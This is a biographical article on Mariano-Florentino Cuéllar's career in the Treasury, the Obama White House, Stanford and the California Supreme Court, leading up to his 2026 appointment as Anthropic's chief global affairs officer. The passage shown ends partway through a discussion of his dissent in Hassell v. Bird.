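# Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar's career in government, law and AI policy before he joined Anthropic

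## The post Cuéllar took in August 2026 and the outline of his career

Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who goes by Tino, is an American legal scholar and former judge who runs policy and government relations at the AI company Anthropic. The company announced his appointment on 4 August 2026, when he was 54, and created the title of chief global affairs officer for him. He had previously worked at the US Treasury and in Barack Obama's White House, spent fourteen years on the law faculty at Stanford University, and sat on the California Supreme Court for nearly seven years. His last long job before Anthropic was as president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a foreign policy research institute.

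Anthropic, based in San Francisco, develops the Claude AI models. The strongest of these are frontier models, a term that appears in much of Cuéllar's recent work. A frontier model is among the most capable AI models of its time and is usually trained with very large amounts of computing power. Because a model at the frontier one year can fall well behind it the next, a law on frontier models has to set its own threshold.

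Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Anthropic (2026) describes that purpose as ensuring a safe transition through transformative AI. An outside body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, selects members of the company's board, and Cuéllar was a trustee from January 2026 until he took the new job. In June 2026, Anthropic confidentially submitted a draft registration statement to the US Securities and Exchange Commission in preparation for selling shares to the public.

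The new post covers policy, international engagement and relations with governments worldwide, according to Anthropic's announcement. Policy work at an AI company largely means deciding which laws to support or oppose and then arguing for that position, as Anthropic did when it endorsed SB 53, California's 2025 law on large AI developers. Jeffrey Dastin of Reuters (2026) wrote in *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy* that Cuéllar reports to Daniela Amodei, the company's president, and works from the San Francisco headquarters. He manages relations with the US government and with the many other countries where Anthropic is expanding.

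His duties, as announced, are all outward-facing. They don't include authority over how Anthropic trains its models or when it releases them, though negotiating with governments about those models will presumably give him some influence on both.

The appointment drew attention because Democrats had made all of Cuéllar's political appointments, while the new job required him to find common ground with a Republican administration. That administration had penalised Anthropic twice that year, once over military use of its technology and once over foreign access to its best models. An Anthropic spokesperson told Dastin that the company had chosen a "consensus builder".

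### Early life and education

Cuéllar was born on 27 July 1972 in Matamoros, a Mexican city across the Rio Grande from Brownsville, Texas. He first went to school on both sides of the border, and for several years he walked across it every day to attend school in Brownsville, according to *Justice Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar*, a biography on SCOCAL, a Stanford website about the California Supreme Court. His parents were educators from northern Mexico. When he was 14, the family moved to Calexico, a small California town across the border from the much larger city of Mexicali, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Two elected to Harvard Corporation* (2019). He graduated from Calexico High School, then studied government and political psychology at Harvard, where he earned his first degree in 1993.

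Cuéllar became a US citizen at 21, according to the announcement of his appointment as the Carnegie Endowment's next president (Carnegie Endowment, 2021). He turned 21 in July 1993, so he attended college as a foreign national and became a citizen around the time he left or within the following year.

His graduate training in law and political science overlapped. Stanford Law School's *Mariano-Florentino (Tino) Cuéllar* lists a master's in political science from Stanford in 1996, a law degree from Yale in 1997 and a doctorate in political science from Stanford in 2000. He took his first government job, at the Treasury, after finishing the law degree and before finishing the doctorate. The combination carried over into his teaching at Stanford, where one of his subjects was administrative law, which governs how government agencies make rules and decisions and how courts review them. In that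 field, a political scientist's interest in how agencies actually behave is directly useful to a lawyer.

Cuéllar's wife, Lucy H. Koh, is a judge on the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which hears appeals from federal trial courts in California and other western states. When Cuéllar joined Anthropic, the company's suit against the Department of Defense was before a federal trial judge in San Francisco, according to *Former Justice Cuellar joins Anthropic as global affairs chief* (2026) in the Daily Journal, a California legal newspaper. An appeal would normally go to the Ninth Circuit. Federal law disqualifies a judge whose spouse is an officer of a party, so Koh would almost certainly have to stay out of it.

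### Posts from 1997 to 2026

Most of the dates of Cuéllar's career come from institutions that employed him, and they largely agree. The Carnegie Endowment's announcement gives 1 November 2021 as the start of his presidency, but sources differ on when it ended. In January 2026 the Carnegie Endowment (2026) announced that he would step down that July, and Dastin also gives July as the end of his term. Carnegie's later profile page, *Mariano-Florentino (Tino) Cuéllar*, gives June. The difference may be only a few days, since a term that ran to the end of June would lead directly into the Stanford posts he took up in July.

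He held those Stanford posts very briefly. He became director of the Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences (CASBS), a research centre that brings in scholars on residential fellowships, and of the Knight-Hennessy Scholars, a programme that pays for up to three years of graduate study. He gave up both from 10 August, according to Social Science Space's *Cuéllar Leaving Newly Begun Post at CASBS for Global Policy Role* (2026). He had also returned to the law faculty when he took those posts, and he is on leave from his professorship there.

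The record is thinner for two advisory boards under President Joe Biden. The White House's *President Biden Announces Key Appointments to Boards and Commissions* (31 May 2024) says that Biden intended to appoint Cuéllar to the President's Intelligence Advisory Board. The accompanying biography already lists him as a member of the State Department's Foreign Affairs Policy Board, so that appointment came earlier. CASBS's *Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to return to Stanford*, published before he came back as the centre's director, covers his first period on the Stanford faculty and his years as chairman of the CASBS board.

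The table counts a post as full-time if it was his main occupation. Boards, commissions and task forces count as part-time.

| Dates | Post | Full-time or part-time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997–1999 | Senior adviser to the Under Secretary for Enforcement, US Treasury | Full-time | SCOCAL |
| 2000–2001 | Law clerk to Chief Judge Mary Schroeder, US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit | Full-time | SCOCAL |
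| 2001–2015 | Law faculty, Stanford University; full professor from 2007 | Full-time, with leave for government service | Harvard Gazette; CASBS |
| 2008–2009 | Co-chair, Immigration Policy Working Group, Obama-Biden transition | Temporary, on leave from Stanford | Harvard Gazette |
| 2009–2010 | Special Assistant to the President for Justice and Regulatory Policy, White House Domestic Policy Council | Full-time, on leave from Stanford | SCOCAL |
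| 2010–2015 | Council member, Administrative Conference of the United States | Part-time | Carnegie Endowment |
| 2011–2013 | Co-chair, Equity and Excellence Commission, US Department of Education | Part-time | Carnegie Endowment |
| 2011–2013 | Co-director, Center for International Security and Cooperation, Stanford | Part of his Stanford job | SCOCAL |
| 2013–2015 | Director, Freeman Spogli Institute for International Studies, Stanford | Part of his Stanford job | Harvard Gazette |
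| January 2015–2021 | Justice, California Supreme Court | Full-time | SCOCAL; Daily Journal |
| 2016–2021 | Chair of the board, CASBS | Part-time | CASBS |
| From 2017 | Harvard Board of Overseers, then the Harvard Corporation from July 2019 | Part-time | Harvard Gazette |
| By 2019 | Trustee of the Hewlett Foundation; its chair by May 2024 | Part-time | Harvard Gazette; White House |
| November 2021–June or July 2026 | President, Carnegie Endowment | Full-time | Carnegie Endowment; Carnegie Endowment |
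| During the Carnegie presidency | Co-chair, Task Force on Nuclear Proliferation and U.S. National Security | Part-time | Carnegie Endowment |
| By May 2024 | Foreign Affairs Policy Board, US State Department | Part-time | White House |
| From 2024 | President's Intelligence Advisory Board | Part-time | White House |
| 2024–2025 | Co-leader, Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models | Part-time | Social Science Space; CASBS |
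| January–August 2026 | Trustee, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Part-time | Anthropic; Anthropic |
| July–10 August 2026 | Director of CASBS and of the Knight-Hennessy Scholars, Stanford | Full-time | Social Science Space |
| From August 2026 | Chief global affairs officer, Anthropic | Full-time | Anthropic |

Anthropic is the first business Cuéllar has worked for full-time. Each of his earlier full-time jobs was in a government, a court, a university or a non-profit institute.

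His official biographies often say that he served in three presidential administrations. He worked at the Treasury during Bill Clinton's second term and at the White House under Obama, and he sat on the two advisory boards under Biden while running the Carnegie Endowment. When Governor Jerry Brown nominated him to the California Supreme Court in 2014, Brown credited him with service to two presidents. His full-time work in the executive branch comes to about two years at the Treasury and less than two at the White House. Some of that work was fairly senior. He was a Special Assistant to the President at the Domestic Policy Council, which coordinates the president's domestic policy. Special Assistants are part of the White House's senior policy staff, though they rank below Deputy Assistants and Assistants. But he has spent far more of his working life at Stanford and on the California bench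 than in federal office.

Cuéllar's part-time posts differ a good deal in responsibility. Congress created the Equity and Excellence Commission to advise the Secretary of Education on achievement gaps between pupils in American public schools. The Administrative Conference is a small federal agency that works on making government programmes fairer and more efficient. The Intelligence Advisory Board, which can have up to 16 members, gives the president an independent view of how well the intelligence agencies are working. Unlike these bodies, the 13-member Harvard Corporation runs an institution and is legally responsible for the university's money and property. When Stanford announced his return in 2026, Cuéllar was still a member of the Corporation and chairman of the William & Flora Hewlett Foundation, a large private grant-maker in California.

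Several of his part-time roles concerned AI, the earliest of them before the current generation of chatbots. In 2019, while he was a judge, he chaired the advisory board of AI Now, then a New York University initiative that studied the social effects of AI. The California working group followed five years later at Governor Gavin Newsom's request, and Cuéllar worked on it while president of Carnegie.

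He has also sat on the boards of Inflection AI, a company that develops AI models, and LawZero, a non-profit that does research on AI safety, according to his profiles at Stanford Law School and the Carnegie Endowment. Both profiles still list him as an Anthropic trustee, a position he gave up in August, so they don't reliably show whether he kept the other two seats after joining Anthropic's management. This matters most for Inflection, because staying on its board would make an Anthropic executive a director of another AI company.

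## The Treasury, Stanford and the Obama White House, 1997 to 2014

### The Treasury's enforcement office

Cuéllar worked several summers in Washington and spent some time on Bill Clinton's re-election campaign, according to Stanford Law School's 2013 profile *Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar Governing Security*. After finishing his law degree in 1997, he took his first federal job, as senior adviser to the Treasury's Under Secretary for Enforcement. Congress broke up that part of the Treasury a few years after he left.

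The Treasury did a great deal of police work in the 1990s. Its enforcement side included the Customs Service, the Secret Service, the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms, and the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, which analyses financial data for investigators. When Cuéllar arrived, the under secretary was Raymond Kelly, later New York City's police commissioner. In *Treasury Under Secretary Raymond W. Kelly Before the Senate Appropriations Subcommittee*, Kelly asked for $3.2 billion and 26,580 staff for the 1999 fiscal year, excluding the tax service's criminal investigators. He called money laundering one of the bureaus' most important concerns. Unusually, the Treasury could both regulate banks and investigate the people who used them.

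Cuéllar worked on domestic and international financial crime, border coordination and anti-corruption measures, according to *Policy Working Groups*, a 2008 web page from the Obama-Biden Transition. The page doesn't link him to any particular rule or investigation.

In 2003, Cuéllar criticized the system he had advised on. In *The tenuous relationship between the fight against money laundering and the disruption...*, he argued that the fight against laundering "delivers less than what it promises". He divided the system into three parts: the criminal statutes that prosecutors use, the rules that regulators apply to banks, and the detection work of investigators. The statutes define laundering so broadly that who ends up in court depends on whom investigators catch. Investigators mostly rely on older methods, such as undercover drug operations and complaints from fraud victims.

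Laundering charges therefore tend to lengthen the sentences of people the police would have caught anyway. Professional launderers and the heads of criminal networks, the supposed targets, are harder to detect. Cuéllar thought the system was even less suited to stopping terrorist finance, because that money may come from legal sources and never take the form of cash. The September 11 hijackers received their money through almost a dozen wire transfers from the United Arab Emirates.

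He blamed this on incentives, not bad intentions. Legislators, prosecutors, investigators and regulators all had reasons to go easy on some targets and hard on others. He thought better audit trails and closer analysis of banks' reports on suspicious transactions were defensible, but he expected politics to get in the way and declined to predict the results. He ended cautiously, without recommending more money or wider powers for his old office.

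### Stanford and *Governing Security*

Between the Treasury and Stanford, Cuéllar finished his doctorate and spent a year as a law clerk for Mary Schroeder, chief judge of the Ninth Circuit. Law clerks research cases and help draft opinions. The clerkship was his only full-time job in a court before he became a judge.

He joined the Stanford law faculty in 2001. He taught administrative, criminal and international law, according to the Office of Governor Edmund G. Brown Jr.'s *Governor Brown Selects Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar for California Supreme Court* (2014). In outside work related to his research, he testified to Congress on immigration and the separation of powers, joined the board of the refugee rights group Asylum Access, and served on a Silicon Valley task force on aviation security.

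Cuéllar's first book, *Governing Security* (2013), uses the histories of two American security agencies to explain how such agencies got their shape. Franklin Roosevelt created the Federal Security Agency in 1939, and it eventually became the Department of Health and Human Services. George W. Bush's administration set up the Department of Homeland Security after the attacks of September 2001. The new department took over the Customs Service and the Secret Service from the Treasury, where Cuéllar had once helped to oversee them.

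Roosevelt's reorganisation put public health, education, civil defence, weapons research and economic support for households in one agency, and called it all security. This helped him persuade the public that pensions and vaccination programmes were part of the nation's defences. Bush combined 22 departments and agencies, but he defined the new department's purpose more narrowly, as protection against external threats, above all terrorism.

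Cuéllar concluded from this that a law's effect on the public depends not only on what it tells an agency to do, but also on who controls the agency, what other duties it has and how much money it gets. Politicians know this, so they fight over how agencies are organised as well as over the law. In his account, Americans' security goals came out of overlapping disputes about presidential power, agencies' independence and which risks mattered most, never from an orderly technical process. A crisis, or the expectation of one, tended to intensify those disputes.

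Cuéllar's practical advice, which he called tentative, was that presidents shouldn't rush an expansion, should be clear about a new agency's purpose, and should provide enough resources for that purpose. His main evidence was the Department of Homeland Security, which had orders to put terrorism first while continuing all the other work of its component agencies. He told Stanford Law School that it was "not surprising" that the department botched the recovery from Hurricane Katrina in 2005, given the recent reorganisation and the department's unclear instructions.

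Cuéllar described the book as mainly descriptive and interpretive, and its two cases can't establish a general theory of how governments build agencies. Choice, a review magazine for university libraries, named the book an outstanding academic title for 2013. At a Stanford event for the book, his colleague David Engstrom connected its subject with Cuéllar's childhood on the Mexican border, saying the book was really about the border between domestic policy and national security and the boundaries between agencies. *Law School celebrates Cuéllar's book on national security organizations*, from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), reports Engstrom's remarks. Cuéllar was co-directing the center at the time.

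He had developed the idea for the book while working in the White House. He came to that job through Barack Obama's first presidential campaign.

### The immigration group in the Obama transition

Cuéllar advised Obama's 2008 campaign. Two weeks after the election, the transition office named him to lead its working group on immigration, according to the San Jose Mercury News' *Obama Taps Stanford Professors, Google Exec To Lead Policy Advisory Teams* (2008). He shared the job with T. Alexander Aleinikoff, dean of Georgetown's law school, who had been a senior official at the Immigration and Naturalization Service under Clinton. The group had eight other members. Its task was to turn Obama's campaign promises on immigration into a plan for legislation and executive action.

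The plan had to deal with an estimated 12 million people in the country without legal status. Bush had tried to combine tougher enforcement with a path to legal status and a guest worker programme, but couldn't get a bill through Congress. Hendricks (2008), in *Stanford professor leads Obama immigration team*, listed other decisions the new president faced: whether to back the electronic system that employers used to check workers' status, how to fix the slow bureaucracy at the citizenship agency, and whether to continue raids on undocumented immigrants.

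Cuéllar declined to be interviewed for that article, so it relies on three people who knew him or his work. Two had personal ties to him. Peter Schuck had taught him at Yale and counted him as a friend, and John Trasviña, a civil rights lawyer, had encouraged him to work in Washington. Muzaffar Chishti of the Migration Policy Institute, a research group, said that Aleinikoff knew immigration law in depth, while Cuéllar brought a broader view that took in trade and economic development in the countries that migrants left. Chishti also expected him to be "very responsive to the concerns of American workers".

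Immigrant advocates also welcomed the choice, according to *Immigration advocates look warmly at Obama's choice of leadership for task force*, from Fi2W, a journalism project on immigrant communities. Cuéllar had called the state of American immigration a humanitarian crisis.

Very little of the legislative plan became law. Congress didn't vote on a comprehensive immigration bill in 2009 or 2010. The Dream Act, a narrower bill for people brought to the country as children, failed in the Senate in December 2010. The recession and the long fight over health care left little room for immigration, so the failure is weak evidence about the quality of the group's work. Still, immigration was the first subject Obama's team put Cuéllar in charge of, and the laws his biographers connect with him are all on other subjects.

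### Special Assistant to the President for Justice and Regulatory Policy

Cuéllar took leave from Stanford in early 2009 to join the Domestic Policy Council as Special Assistant to the President for Justice and Regulatory Policy. His salary that July was $98,000, according to the Executive Office of the President's *Annual Report to Congress on White House Office Staff* (2009). The council's director, Melody Barnes, earned $172,200.

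In the White House, "special assistant" is the third of three senior ranks whose holders receive a commission from the president, whereas in most organisations it means a junior aide. Hennessey (2009), formerly George W. Bush's chief economic policy aide, explained in *Senior staff* that Assistants to the President report to the president directly and run parts of the staff. Deputy Assistants and Special Assistants also formally work for the president, but they report through an Assistant. Kumar (2017) noted in *White House Staff and Organization* that law and budget limit a president to 25 Assistants, 25 Deputy Assistants and around 70 Special Assistants.

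Hennessey used to joke that Assistants made the key recommendations, Deputies made everything happen and "Specials are the experts". His description of how a decision reached Bush shows what that meant:

1. A Special Assistant held one or more meetings with assistant secretaries from the departments concerned, and prepared the issue for the next level.
2. A Deputy Assistant took it up with deputy secretaries and other more senior officials.
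3. An Assistant took it to Cabinet secretaries.
4. The same group then discussed it with the president.

Hennessey warned that every White House works differently, but if the Obama council followed roughly the same pattern, Cuéllar would have had the most influence at the start, when officials worked out the options and settled what they could among themselves. Barnes and her deputy, Heather Higginbottom, both outranked him, so he would have needed their support whenever a dispute went higher.

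Clinton established the Domestic Policy Council by executive order in August 1993. It oversees development of the president's domestic agenda and coordinates the agencies that carry it out, according to the United States Government Manual's *Office of Policy Development* (2009). Departments run the programmes and issue the regulations, so an official in Cuéllar's position gets results by getting agencies to agree and by telling legislators what the president will accept. This work leaves little public record, so it is hard to check afterwards who deserves credit for a law.

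His portfolio seems to have been broad from early on. In March 2009 CISAC announced that he would direct criminal justice and immigration policy at the council. Stanford Law School's *Stanford Law Professor Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to be appointed by President Barack Obama* (2010), published on 9 July, shortly after he came back, also lists food safety, public health, support for state and local police, border coordination, the integration of immigrants, and openness in how agencies make rules. The law school's 2013 profile adds federal sentencing and civil rights. He was in the White House for a year and a half at most, so he can't have worked on all of these in equal depth.

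The regulatory half of his title overlapped with other offices. Since 1993, Executive Order 12866 has required agencies to send their major rules to the White House for review before issuing them. In January 2009 Obama called for the order to be reconsidered, and he soon cancelled changes that Bush had made to it, according to the Center for Effective Government's *Beginning Steps toward a Regulatory Reform Agenda*. But the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, part of the president's budget office, was responsible for the reviews, and Obama didn't issue his own order on regulatory review until January 2011, at least six months after Cuéllar had returned to Stanford.

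### The measures credited to him

Most of the achievements that accounts of his career link to this job have the same timing problem. Congress passed only one of the four laws while he was there.

| Measure | Completed | Final votes in Congress | Republicans in favour | Was Cuéllar still at the White House? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act | June 2009 | Senate 79–17; House 307–97 | More than 20 senators; about 70 House members | Yes |
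| Quadrennial Homeland Security Review | February 2010 | None needed | Not applicable | Almost certainly |
| Fair Sentencing Act | August 2010 | Senate by unanimous consent; House by voice vote | No recorded count | No |
| Repeal of "Don't Ask, Don't Tell" | December 2010 | Senate 65–31; House 250–175 | 8 senators; 15 House members | No |
| FDA Food Safety Modernization Act | January 2011 | Senate 73–25; House 215–144 | 15 senators; 10 House members | No |

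The tobacco law is the best documented of these. Stanford Law School said in 2010 that he had "negotiated key provisions" of it, but didn't name them. The act gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) power over the manufacture and marketing of tobacco products for the first time. The agency had claimed that power in the 1990s, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2000 that Congress had never granted it. The new law banned most flavoured cigarettes, with a large exception for menthol, required bigger health warnings, and stopped companies from describing cigarettes as "light" or "mild". The FDA could lower the nicotine in cigarettes, but it couldn't eliminate nicotine or ban cigarettes.

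More than half of the Senate's Republicans supported the bill, while most House Republicans opposed it. The industry was divided too, with Philip Morris in favour and its main rivals against. Cuéllar joined after the main bargain had been struck. The House had already passed a very similar bill in July 2008, by 326 to 102, despite a veto threat from the Bush administration. He would have had only a few months to work on the remaining details before Obama signed the law in June 2009, but negotiating the text of a major health law was still substantial work for a new Special Assistant.

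Food safety took much longer. By early 2009, salmonella in one peanut company's products had sickened hundreds of people across the country. In March, Obama set up a Food Safety Working Group under his secretaries of health and agriculture, and it presented its findings in July. OMB Watch (2009), a group that followed federal regulation, described the new agenda as one of prevention and protection. The old system mainly reacted to outbreaks, and the administration wanted agencies to stop contamination before food reached the shops. Some of the changes, such as a new FDA rule against salmonella in eggs, needed no legislation.

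The rest needed a new law. The House passed a food safety bill in July 2009 with 54 Republican votes, and a Senate committee approved its own version without opposition that November. Cuéllar was at the White House for both votes. The full Senate didn't vote until November 2010. Its bill included fees, and the Constitution requires revenue measures to begin in the House, so both chambers had to pass the text again in the last days of the session. By then, almost all House Republicans were voting against it.

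The act made food companies write plans to prevent contamination and made importers check their foreign suppliers. It also let the FDA order recalls, most of which it could previously only request. The Department of Agriculture continued to regulate meat and poultry.

Accounts of Cuéllar's part in this agree that he worked on food safety but give little detail. The 2010 release mentions "improving food safety", and Parker (2014), writing for Stanford's news service, mentions work on enhancing food safety laws. These descriptions are consistent with his having helped to prepare the administration's position as a White House official and seen the bill through its early stages. He had no official part in the final months, when supporters had to rescue the bill.

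The Fair Sentencing Act changed a 1986 rule that set the same five-year mandatory minimum sentence for five grams of crack cocaine as for 500 grams of powder. Most of the people convicted under the crack provisions were black, and by 2009 many members of both parties thought the difference indefensible. The act raised the five-year threshold for crack to 28 grams, which cut the ratio from 100:1 to about 18:1, and it abolished the five-year minimum for simple possession.

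The Obama administration had asked Congress to treat the two forms of the drug equally. The figure of 18 came from a compromise between Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Jeff Sessions, a Republican, which the Senate Judiciary Committee approved 19 to 0 in March 2010. Cuéllar was responsible for criminal justice policy at the council during much of this, and both Parker and the 2013 profile include sentencing in his work. The July 2010 release, the most detailed account from the time, doesn't mention sentencing. The most likely explanation is that the bill hadn't yet passed the House, but the omission makes it harder to tell how much he contributed to the deal.

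Cuéllar represented the Domestic Policy Council as officials prepared the first Quadrennial Homeland Security Review. Congress had ordered the Department of Homeland Security to re-examine its goals every four years. The review came out in February 2010 and changed no law. It set out five missions: preventing terrorism, securing the borders, enforcing immigration law, protecting computer networks and preparing for disasters. This was a wider idea of homeland security than the one Cuéllar criticised in his book, and closer to Roosevelt's. Many agencies took part, so nobody can safely attribute the change to him.

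"Don't Ask, Don't Tell" is the weakest case. A 1993 law let gay men and lesbians serve in the armed forces only if they kept their sexuality secret. Obama promised in January 2010 to end the policy, and in May the White House accepted a compromise that delayed repeal until the Pentagon had finished a study and the forces were formally certified as ready. Congress voted for repeal on those terms in December, and it took effect in September 2011.

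Some accounts of Cuéllar's career credit him with helping to bring about the repeal. His portfolio included civil rights, according to the 2013 profile, so he may well have worked on the question in early 2010. But neither that profile nor the 2010 release lists the repeal among his work. The Pentagon and the armed services committees made the main decisions, mostly after he had left.

He seems to have worked on subjects where a Democratic White House could win Republican votes, and to have personally taken part in the tobacco negotiation. The evidence supports saying that he helped prepare the other laws, but not that he got them through Congress.

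### The Administrative Conference and the education commission

Cuéllar remained involved in federal policy after he returned to Stanford. In July 2010 Obama chose him for the council of the Administrative Conference of the United States. The agency dated from 1964, and its revival after a 14-year hiatus had support across ideological lines, including from Supreme Court justices Antonin Scalia and Stephen Breyer.

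The council oversees the agency's work and sets its priorities. Its other new members included Ted Olson, who had argued for George W. Bush in the case that settled the 2000 election and then served as his solicitor general, and Patricia Wald, whom Jimmy Carter had appointed to a federal appeals court. Cuéllar served on the council until 2015.

This was cooperation across party lines, but it was not demanding. The conference mostly recommends improvements in procedure, which lawyers of both parties can often agree on, and agencies can ignore its advice. The conference later commissioned a study of federal agencies' use of AI that Cuéllar wrote with Engstrom and two others.

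From 2011 to 2013, Cuéllar and Christopher Edley, the dean of Berkeley's law school, led the 27-member Equity and Excellence Commission. It dealt with a more divisive subject, unequal school funding. American schools get much of their money from local property taxes, so poor districts often have less to spend on pupils who need more help.

The commission issued its report, *For Each and Every Child*, unanimously in February 2013, despite substantial disagreements among its members. The members included the presidents of both national teachers' unions and Eric Hanushek, an economist known for arguing that extra spending doesn't reliably improve results and that it should be easier for schools to dismiss bad teachers. The report called for fairer school funding, better preparation and pay for teachers, more preschool education, help for pupils with the effects of poverty, and stronger accountability.

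A unanimous report from such a group suggests that the co-chairs were good at finding language its members could accept. The breadth of the agenda probably helped, since each camp could find its own priorities in it and nobody had to decide which to fund first. The commission had no power to carry out the agenda. When Congress rewrote the main federal schools law in 2015, it left school finance largely to the states.

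### Running institutes at Stanford

Cuéllar spent most of his time in these years at Stanford, where he moved from teaching into management. In 2011 he became co-director of CISAC, which brings together scientists and social scientists to work on nuclear weapons, terrorism and other security problems. By custom, the center has one director from each group. Cuéllar's first co-director was Siegfried Hecker, a former head of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory.

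In July 2013 he took over the parent body, the Freeman Spogli Institute for International Studies, which then oversaw 11 research centres and programmes. This was a much bigger administrative job, in which he had to persuade faculty from across the university and raise money. During his first year the institute opened an International Policy Implementation Lab, where researchers worked on practical problems of health, security and government abroad. It also started a university-wide programme on global poverty with the business school and expanded students' opportunities to do research in countries such as India and Brazil.

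Cuéllar gave that account himself to Parker in July 2014, just after Brown had nominated him to the state's highest court, and the senior colleagues quoted alongside him were congratulating him as he was leaving. He ran the institute for only about a year and a half, so it is hard to judge how well the new programmes turned out under his direction. He paid attention to fundraising, and told Parker that it had helped the institute's work on nuclear security and cybersecurity.

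Cuéllar also helped lead the Stanford Cyber Initiative, which drew on law, computer science and the social sciences to study the security and social effects of digital technology. In November 2014 the William & Flora Hewlett Foundation, whose board he later chaired, gave Stanford $15 million for the initiative. Less than two months later, he left for the California Supreme Court.

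## Justice of the California Supreme Court, 2015 to 2021

### Nomination and confirmation

Jerry Brown nominated Cuéllar to the California Supreme Court on 22 July 2014 to succeed Marvin Baxter, a conservative justice who was retiring. Brown had reportedly considered him for a 2011 vacancy that went to Goodwin Liu, a Berkeley law professor, according to *Stanford law professor Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar nominated to Supreme Court* (2014), a post on At the Lectern, a law firm's blog about the court.

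Cuéllar was a registered Democrat and had never been a judge. Brown told a reporter that this lack of judicial experience didn't worry him, since the influential judges Earl Warren and Roger Traynor had also had none when they joined the bench. He called Cuéllar "brilliant" and said he had read the first and last chapters of Cuéllar's doctoral dissertation. He also acknowledged that Cuéllar's Latino background counted in his favour, according to At the Lectern's *Governor says Latino descent a plus* (2014). Half of California's schoolchildren were of Latin American descent, and Brown wanted them to see people like themselves in positions of power.

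Brown's judicial appointments had once hurt him badly. In 1977, during his first period as governor, he made Rose Bird chief justice, and voters removed her nine years later after she voted to overturn every death sentence that came before her. The Los Angeles Times' *With Cuéllar, Brown makes another solid choice for state’s high court* (2014) contrasted her with his new choices, whom it called "solid, moderately liberal jurists".

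The state bar's vetting panel gave Cuéllar its highest rating, and a three-member commission approved him unanimously on 28 August 2014, with nobody testifying against him. At the Lectern's *Cuéllar confirmed; election next* (2014) lists the commission's members as Chief Justice Tani Cantil-Sakauye, Attorney General Kamala Harris and a senior appeal judge, Joan Dempsey Klein. Voters approved him in a yes-or-no vote that November, and he took his seat on 5 January 2015.

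The court has seven justices and is the final authority on what California's laws and constitution mean. The US Supreme Court can overrule it only on federal questions. The California court chooses most of its cases from those the state's Courts of Appeal have already decided, though it must review every death sentence. Before the lawyers argue a case, one justice circulates a draft opinion and the others respond in writing. This lets the justices settle differences early, and most of the court's decisions are unanimous.

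When Cuéllar joined the court, Republican governors had appointed four of the seven justices. Some observers still expected a liberal majority, because Kathryn Werdegar, a Republican appointee, sometimes voted with Brown's three new justices, according to SCOCAblog's *Opinion Analysis*. Two of Cuéllar's best-known opinions are dissents from 2018, after Werdegar had retired. Leondra Kruger, another Brown appointee, cast the deciding vote in both cases.

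### *People v. Buza*: DNA from people under arrest

In January 2009 a San Francisco police officer saw Mark Buza running from a police car whose tyres were burning. Police arrested him, and at the county jail a deputy asked him to swab the inside of his cheek for a DNA sample. Buza refused. Under Proposition 69, which voters had passed in 2004, everyone arrested for a felony had to give a sample, and refusing was a crime. A jury convicted him of arson and of refusing to give the sample.

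A Court of Appeal threw out the refusal conviction twice. Between those two decisions, the US Supreme Court ruled in *Maryland v. King* (2013) that police may take DNA when they book someone arrested for a serious offence. That ruling settled most of the argument under the federal constitution, so the Court of Appeal relied on California's constitution the second time.

In *People v. Buza* (2018), four justices of the California Supreme Court restored the conviction. Kruger's majority opinion held only that the state could demand a DNA sample from someone validly arrested for a serious felony, as part of routine booking. She expressed no view on people whom police had arrested wrongly or prosecutors never charged. Her main reasons were that the swab was a slight intrusion, that the database held only a numerical profile from parts of the DNA with no known link to any trait, and that misuse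 of a sample could bring three years in prison. Anyone cleared could also apply to have the records destroyed. She added that courts should be slow to strike down a measure that voters had passed.

Cuéllar would have struck down the requirement for everyone arrested for a felony. Liu joined him, as did a Court of Appeal judge temporarily filling Werdegar's seat.

He began with the California constitution, which, unlike the federal one, mentions privacy by name. He thought the majority had assumed that *King* gave the answer and then asked whether there was a good enough reason to depart from it. In his view, a state court should decide for itself what its own constitution protects, regardless of which court rules first.

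Cuéllar then examined whether the system served the purposes the state gave for it. The state said it needed DNA to identify people in custody and to decide on bail and housing. But a profile took about 30 days to produce, by which time many people had left jail, while a fingerprint search took about 27 minutes. The more plausible purpose was to solve old crimes, and the state reported more than 31,000 matches between people arrested and evidence from unsolved cases. Cuéllar accepted this aim as legitimate. He objected that police ordinarily need a reason to suspect a particular person before they search for evidence of a crime, and that an arrest for one offense gives no reason to suspect someone of another.

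He also rejected the analogy with fingerprints, which he likened to "comparing a single piece of fruit to a chain of supermarkets". A fingerprint reveals very little, but the stored sample contains a person's whole genetic code. He thought the state's possession of it was an intrusion even if nobody misused it. Kruger acknowledged that new technology might one day change the analysis, but wouldn't decide the case on speculation.

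In a separate dissent that Cuéllar joined, Liu used state figures to show that 724,492 felony arrests from 2009 to 2016, almost a third of the total, didn't lead to a conviction. The people arrested in those cases had to apply to have their DNA removed, and the state gave the court no figures on how many did.

Buza was poorly placed to bring this challenge because he admitted setting the fire, a judge found grounds for his arrest about a day later, and he would never have qualified to have his sample destroyed. Cuéllar replied that nobody knew this for certain when Buza refused the swab, and that an innocent person in the same position would have to give up their DNA before being cleared or commit a misdemeanour by refusing. That is a strong argument for hearing the case but a weaker one for striking down the whole requirement, because people whom prosecutors had never charged were already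 challenging it in federal court.

Cuéllar considered what would happen if his view prevailed. The legislature had already passed replacement rules that would take effect if the courts struck down the existing ones. Under the new rules, jails would have to wait for a judge to find grounds for the arrest before sending off a sample, and the state would automatically delete the records of people it failed to convict. The wait would add at most two days to a process that took a month.

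EFF, a digital rights group that had filed a brief supporting Buza, called the majority's decision disappointing.

### *Hassell v. Bird*: a court order to remove a review

Three months later Cuéllar dissented again, this time in favour of more power for the courts. Dawn Hassell, a San Francisco lawyer, had briefly represented Ava Bird in an injury claim. After Hassell withdrew, one-star reviews of her firm appeared on Yelp, and she sued Bird for defamation. Bird never appeared in court, so Hassell won by default. The judge awarded her $557,918.85 and ordered both Bird and Yelp to remove the reviews, although Hassell hadn't sued Yelp.

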